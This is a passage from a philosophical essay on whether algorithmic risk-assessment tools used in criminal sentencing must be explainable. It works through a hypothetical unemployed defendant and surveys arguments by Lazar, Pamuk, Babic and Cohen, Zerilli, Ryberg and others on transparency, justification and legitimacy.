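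The list comes closer to meeting the condition about influential facts, because a complete and true list includes every fact that can directly change a score. But it doesn't show which of those facts mattered for Reed. Dancy's method shows this with three reruns. If Reed were 24, he would have 5 points. Without his arrest, he would still have 3 points, so the arrest made no difference to the rating. If he had a job, he would have 1 point and no longer be high risk, so he is in prison because he is unemployed.

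Changing one fact at a time can mislead, though. Another 40-year-old, unemployed and with three arrests, has 6 points. Either having a job or having no arrests would lower the total to 3 but leave the rating the same, so a tester who saw only the rating would conclude that neither fact mattered. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to see the points or change both facts together.

Meeting all three conditions would not justify Reed's sentence. The county would know that he went to prison because he was unemployed, but it would still have to decide whether unemployment is an acceptable reason. Good accuracy figures would not settle whether the tool improves sentencing either, because, as *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* argues, that depends on a theory of how to distribute punishment.

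### Lazar's argument from legitimate power

Lazar starts from power instead of prediction. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials who use these tools have power over other people, which threatens those people's freedom and their standing as equals.
2. Unless something of overwhelming importance is at stake, such power is permissible only if officials follow proper procedures and have the community's authorization.
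3. Officials meet those conditions only if a reasonably competent citizen could find out that they do.
4. When officials rely on an algorithm, citizens can find this out only if the officials can explain the system.

Officials must therefore be able to explain their systems. Lazar thinks they owe this explanation mainly to the political community, though also to the person sentenced.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because it seems possible to follow the rules in secret. Lazar replies that people who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not have an equal relationship with those officials. In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly picks 1,000 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but can't prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey. This argument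 is convincing about authority but less so about procedure, because a judge who follows every rule unobserved has still followed them. The practical conclusion still holds, because a community that cannot check its courts has no good grounds for confidence in them.

Lazar's standard requires much more than a list of measures. Citizens must be able to find out what rule the tool applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar people alike, and which people are responsible for it. In Reed's case, they could ask whether an elected body or a vendor's engineer decided that unemployment should count three times as much as an arrest. Lazar also wants to know whether an equally accurate model would have given a different result. Tool A was equally accurate and would have given Reed 2 points, so he went to prison because the county chose the other tool.

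Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows why a system's decision rule matters as well as its inputs. An automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, and its errors did the most harm to those least able to afford them. A lawsuit revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes in a way that Lazar describes as unconstitutional. A list of its inputs would presumably have included income and benefits, which a benefits agency would normally consider.

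This argument may do little for Reed personally. Officials must be able to explain a decision if called on, but they do not have to explain every one. Where secrecy is necessary, Lazar would let them explain the system to the public's representatives. A legislative committee could inspect Tool B and approve it without Reed seeing the points. Lazar accepts that an illegitimate decision might wrong Reed, but thinks that if the decision is otherwise justified, Reed will often have no valid complaint of his own.

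### An explanation owed to the person sentenced

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation. Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his own, which concerns duties to the community rather than the rights of the person affected. An argument from the affected person's interests needs roughly three premises: people have a strong interest in being able to respond to decisions that seriously affect them, they cannot respond well without knowing the reasons, and the burden of giving reasons does not outweigh that interest.

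Suppose Reed has an offer of a warehouse job that starts next month. From the list of measures, he would know that the job is worth mentioning. If the points were disclosed too, his lawyer would know that the job is the most important fact in the case and would bring the employer to court. The explanation serves this interest only if it reaches Reed before sentencing and covers his own score, so a committee's approval of the tool would not help him. The premise about cost is easy to accept for a table with three rows, but it is more doubtful for a large neural network, which may have no faithful explanation in a form he could use.

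In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that explanations can increase the state's power over the people who receive them. She imagines a child protection algorithm that gives parents counterfactual explanations. Parents might learn that to keep their child they should arrive at appointments on time, give up alcohol or move house. Although they can't examine the reasoning, they have little choice but to comply when so much is at stake. Each parent who complies also makes the algorithm more accurate and therefore harder to reform.

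Reed would be in a similar position if the county told him only that finding a job would make him low risk. This advice is useful, but it treats his unemployment as the problem and leaves the 3 points unquestioned. Pamuk grants that a complete set of counterfactuals need not create this dependence, and a complete set is easy to provide for a short public formula. Pamuk also objects that technical transparency mainly empowers private-sector experts, but this applies only weakly to a sum this short.

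Pamuk proposes justifying the whole system in language the public can understand, by appeal to standards set through politics. One of the paper's cases is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, that uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. If the government published the phrases it looks for, as it might publish a list of measures, students would know what not to post, but the government would not have defended revoking a visa because of a post. In Reed's county, a system-level justification would have to defend treating unemployment as a reason for prison and placing the false alarms on people like him. That would answer Reed's strongest objection, though he would still need his own score to know that the objection applies to him.

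### Babic and Cohen on insincere explanations

Many of these arguments assume that an explanation gives the real reasons for an output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that explainable AI is promoted as giving real reasons but produces rationalizations. They imagine a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives this as the reason. But on other mornings, the judge has released people without the diploma. The clerk's explanation fits that morning's decisions but is false, and the prisoner might spend a year studying for a diploma that would not help him get parole.

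The clerk could equally have found that everyone released that morning wore a blue T-shirt. We would reject that explanation because we know something about how judges think. Babic and Cohen point out that explanation software lacks this knowledge, so it can't separate a plausible coincidence from a silly one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, which can change a tool's inputs and see whether its output changes, like a clerk who gives the judge the same file with a diploma added. The charge of insincerity is fairer when an agency chooses a simplified model that happens to fit one defendant and presents that model's reasons as the tool's. If Reed's county told him that his arrest was the reason for his high rating, his lawyer might waste the hearing disputing an arrest that had not affected the rating.

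The law professor Gillian Hadfield has suggested that people want legitimate reasons, which need not be the actual ones. A bank that relies on an opaque model could tell a rejected applicant that her credit score was too low, if that is true and would be a good ground for rejection. The first of Babic and Cohen's two replies is that people need the actual reasons in order to plan. A pilot who follows another plane without knowing why its pilot really slowed down will slow down at the wrong time on the next flight.

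Babic and Cohen's other reply is more relevant to sentencing. A racist judge might give Black defendants longer sentences and cite their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse may be a good reason in any one case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Someone who checked only whether the stated reason was legitimate would approve every sentence. They conclude that we should prefer interpretable models, whose actual reasons are available, and admit openly when using one would reduce accuracy.

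### Justifying the decision instead

Three years later, the same two scholars shifted their emphasis in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026). They and their co-author still favor interpretable models where they are practical, but doubt that anyone can build them for many systems that work from text or images. For opaque models, they propose asking whether good reasons support an output, instead of looking for the real reasons behind it. In their view, a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

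They argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It isn't necessary because people have relied on paracetamol for decades without anyone fully understanding how it works. To show that it isn't sufficient, they imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that considers all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Understanding this system would make people trust it less. On this view, people can instead demand an acceptable ethical justification for how a decision distributes benefits and harms.

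The sports car example also supports transparency, because without it the patients would have kept trusting a system that didn't deserve their trust. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that understanding can be enough to justify distrust. A defendant usually wants to know whether there are grounds for distrust.

A justification can't always ignore how the score was produced. If the judge argues that burglary is serious enough to deserve a year in prison, the sentence has to be justified without the score. But the judge would have chosen probation without the score, so the case for prison depends on Reed being dangerous, and the score is the evidence for that. Evidence has to be reliable to justify a decision, so the judge needs to know at least how often the tool is wrong about people like Reed and whether it uses facts that a court should ignore. These two requirements are close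 to Dancy's conditions.

Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal. An appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and considers whether the stated reasons are sound, without investigating what actually motivated the judge. This describes many appeals accurately, but it means the defendant has to challenge the facts earlier. If nobody tests the risk score at sentencing, the appeals court may accept it untested.

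Babic and colleagues would respond to the case of the racist judge by examining the pattern of decisions as well as each stated reason. In one of their examples, doctors treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. This might be because the white patients are sicker, or because the doctors' tests more often miss illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues think the justification may fail in the second case. Someone has to investigate how the decisions were made to find out which cause is the real one, so justifiability reduces the need for explanations but doesn't remove it.

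In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar case about credit scoring. Górski distinguishes how people reach a conclusion from how they defend it, and thinks technical explanations address only how they reach it. We don't expect a judge to describe which neurons fired during a trial. But a court can't justify its decision merely by noting that an expert reached a conclusion, and a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score. Similarly, a judge who writes only "high risk" has stated a result without justifying the decision.

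Under the European guidance that Górski quotes, an organization should state the categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile from them, why the profile is relevant to the decision, and how it uses the profile in deciding. A list of measures covers only the categories. Reed's main complaint is about relevance, since the county has never said why a court should care whether he has a job.

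Górski thinks language models could help write such justifications, with safeguards against false statements. But they could also write a persuasive justification for any sentence a court might impose. If a program can defend both prison and probation for Reed from the same file, its fluency is not evidence for either. A court could ask for both justifications before relying on one.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than judges

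Human judges' reasoning is also hard to inspect. Their stated reasons may leave out the influence of a bad mood, a prejudice or a first impression, and the judges may not be aware of it. Some philosophers argue that if courts accept such reasons from judges, they should not demand more from machines.

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* gives the most detailed version of this argument. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human role, we should hold it to the same norms unless there is a reason not to. We assess a council's ban on tall buildings by the council's stated aims and beliefs, without examining the councilors' brains. Such explanations are short and help us predict what the council will do next. According to Zerilli, a short explanation that helps us predict an algorithm's behavior will often be enough to assess whether its decision was justified, even if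 it does not describe the computation.

Zerilli describes a neural network that uses 80 facts about prisoners. Someone might summarize it with a few rules, for example that people over 21 with an offense above 8 on a ten-point scale are high risk, and that people who behaved well are low risk. The rules correctly give a low rating to a well-behaved 18-year-old whose offense scores 7. But for a well-behaved 30-year-old whose offense scores 9, one rule gives a high rating and the other a low one. Zerilli calls the rules crude and notes that such generalizations may hold only near a particular case. A defendant given these rules would have to know whether they hold near his own case.

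Zerilli also cites a study by Dressel and Farid as evidence that age and past convictions are enough to predict a risk tool's output. The study found that those two facts predict new offenses about as accurately as COMPAS does. This doesn't show that they predict COMPAS's output, because two equally accurate tools can give different predictions for the same person, as Tools A and B do for Reed.

The standard of prediction is another weakness. Zerilli wants explanations of machines to predict behavior at least as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions, but concedes that those reasons may rarely predict it well. If so, the requirement is very easy to meet. The more useful point is that even a short explanation can expose a bad reason. If a tool treats someone's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the defense can object without knowing the other 79 inputs.

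Lazar replies that the explanations we expect of officials do not depend on knowing their private thoughts. A judge can state which procedure applied, what evidence the court considered and whether similar defendants got similar sentences. Others can check these statements even if they don't know the judge's motives. An agency could make the same kinds of statements about a risk tool, so requiring them holds the tool to the same standard as the judge.

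By contrast, Babic and Cohen (2023) defended a stricter standard for machines. They argued that we can't fairly require judges to report their true motives, because judges often can't do so. An interpretable model makes the equivalent information available, so we can require it. This argument is convincing for Tool B, where secrecy is a choice, but less convincing for a neural network that reads a whole case file, unless a court can do without the network.

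Another reason to expect more from machines is that they affect more people. One judge's dislike of unemployed defendants affects one courtroom, and a different judge might not share it. Lazar notes that the head of a company like Northpointe can influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. If Tool B's 3 points for unemployment are a mistake, every court that uses the tool repeats it.

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing algorithms with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court achieves. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, agrees that gradual improvement can be worthwhile, but argues that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without some idea of what we are aiming for. It proposes asking whether human or machine judges are better at reaching legitimate sentences.

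Chiao's comparison could favor a tool in Reed's case, but only if the county publishes the points. Many judges probably count unemployment against defendants without saying so, and a public table would at least reveal the practice. The judge still makes the decision after reading the score, so a secret table adds the tool's hidden reasons to any the judge already had, and the judge's partial opacity is a poor reason to accept that.

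### What a judge's duty to give reasons requires

Courts expect judges to give reasons, but Ryberg argues in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022) that this doesn't automatically mean any algorithm they use must be transparent. People often call opacity a problem for sentencing but seldom work out what the problem is. Ryberg looks for an answer in the older debate about why judges should give reasons, and finds that someone can support that practice without committing to a particular view of algorithms.

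The judge could write that Reed has a high score on a tool the county has tested, and that the risk of another burglary outweighs the benefits of probation. Reed can dispute both reasons. To conclude that the judge must also disclose the points, we have to assume that the reasons for a sentence include the reasons behind the evidence. Courts don't always accept this. For example, a judge may rely on a medical report without explaining the chemistry of a blood test.

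This weakens but does not defeat the argument from judges' duty to give reasons, which looked like the best of the five that Deeks offers for demanding explanations. A blood test measures a fact about a patient, and laboratories can check it against other tests. Tool B's 3 points also reflect a choice about whom to treat as dangerous, and judges normally have to defend choices of that kind. The premise is therefore easier to accept for risk scores than for scientific evidence in general.

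Ryberg concludes that there are strong reasons for algorithmic transparency, but that the field lacks empirical research. None of the experiments on judges and members of the public measured whether transparency led to better sentences, which is the most important question. A study could give judges the same files, show the points to only some of them, and check whether those judges were less likely to imprison people like Reed.

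### Punishment as public condemnation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's disapproval as well as causing hardship. Others have built on this idea to argue that there are limits to what courts may leave to algorithms, however accurate or transparent the algorithms become:

1. A sentence should express how seriously the community condemns the crime.
2. It can do so only if someone entitled to speak for the community is responsible for that judgment.
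3. A judge who always adopts a program's recommendation has not made the judgment and is not responsible for it in this sense.
4. If nobody else who can speak for the community is responsible for it either, the sentence fails to express condemnation.

On this view, publishing the formula is not enough to justify a sentence, because the judge could know every weight and still defer to the result without thinking about the crime. A private company can't take the judge's place on its own authority, since nobody has appointed it to speak for the public. But if a legislature debated and passed a points table, the resulting sentences could express the community's view even if a program did the arithmetic. That would require a public formula, or at least close public control over how the vendor designs a secret one.

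The first premise is open to dispute. People who think punishment is meant to prevent crime may not care what a sentence expresses. The guilty verdict might also provide all the condemnation a community needs, leaving the court free to set the length of the sentence by other means. And the argument applies most directly to judges who defer completely to a score. Reed's judge read the score, weighed it against the benefits of probation and decided, so Reed's sentence may well be the judge's own.

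Even so, the idea that a harsher sentence expresses stronger condemnation creates a problem for Reed's sentence. Suppose another 40-year-old with one prior arrest commits an identical burglary but has a job, so he gets 1 point and probation. On this view, the court would then have condemned Reed's burglary more strongly than the other man's, although the crimes were the same. A judge who sent Reed to prison on a hunch about unemployed people would create the same problem without any software. Publishing the points would show everyone the reason for the difference, but the only way to remove that difference is to stop basing the choice between prison and probation on whether a person has a job.
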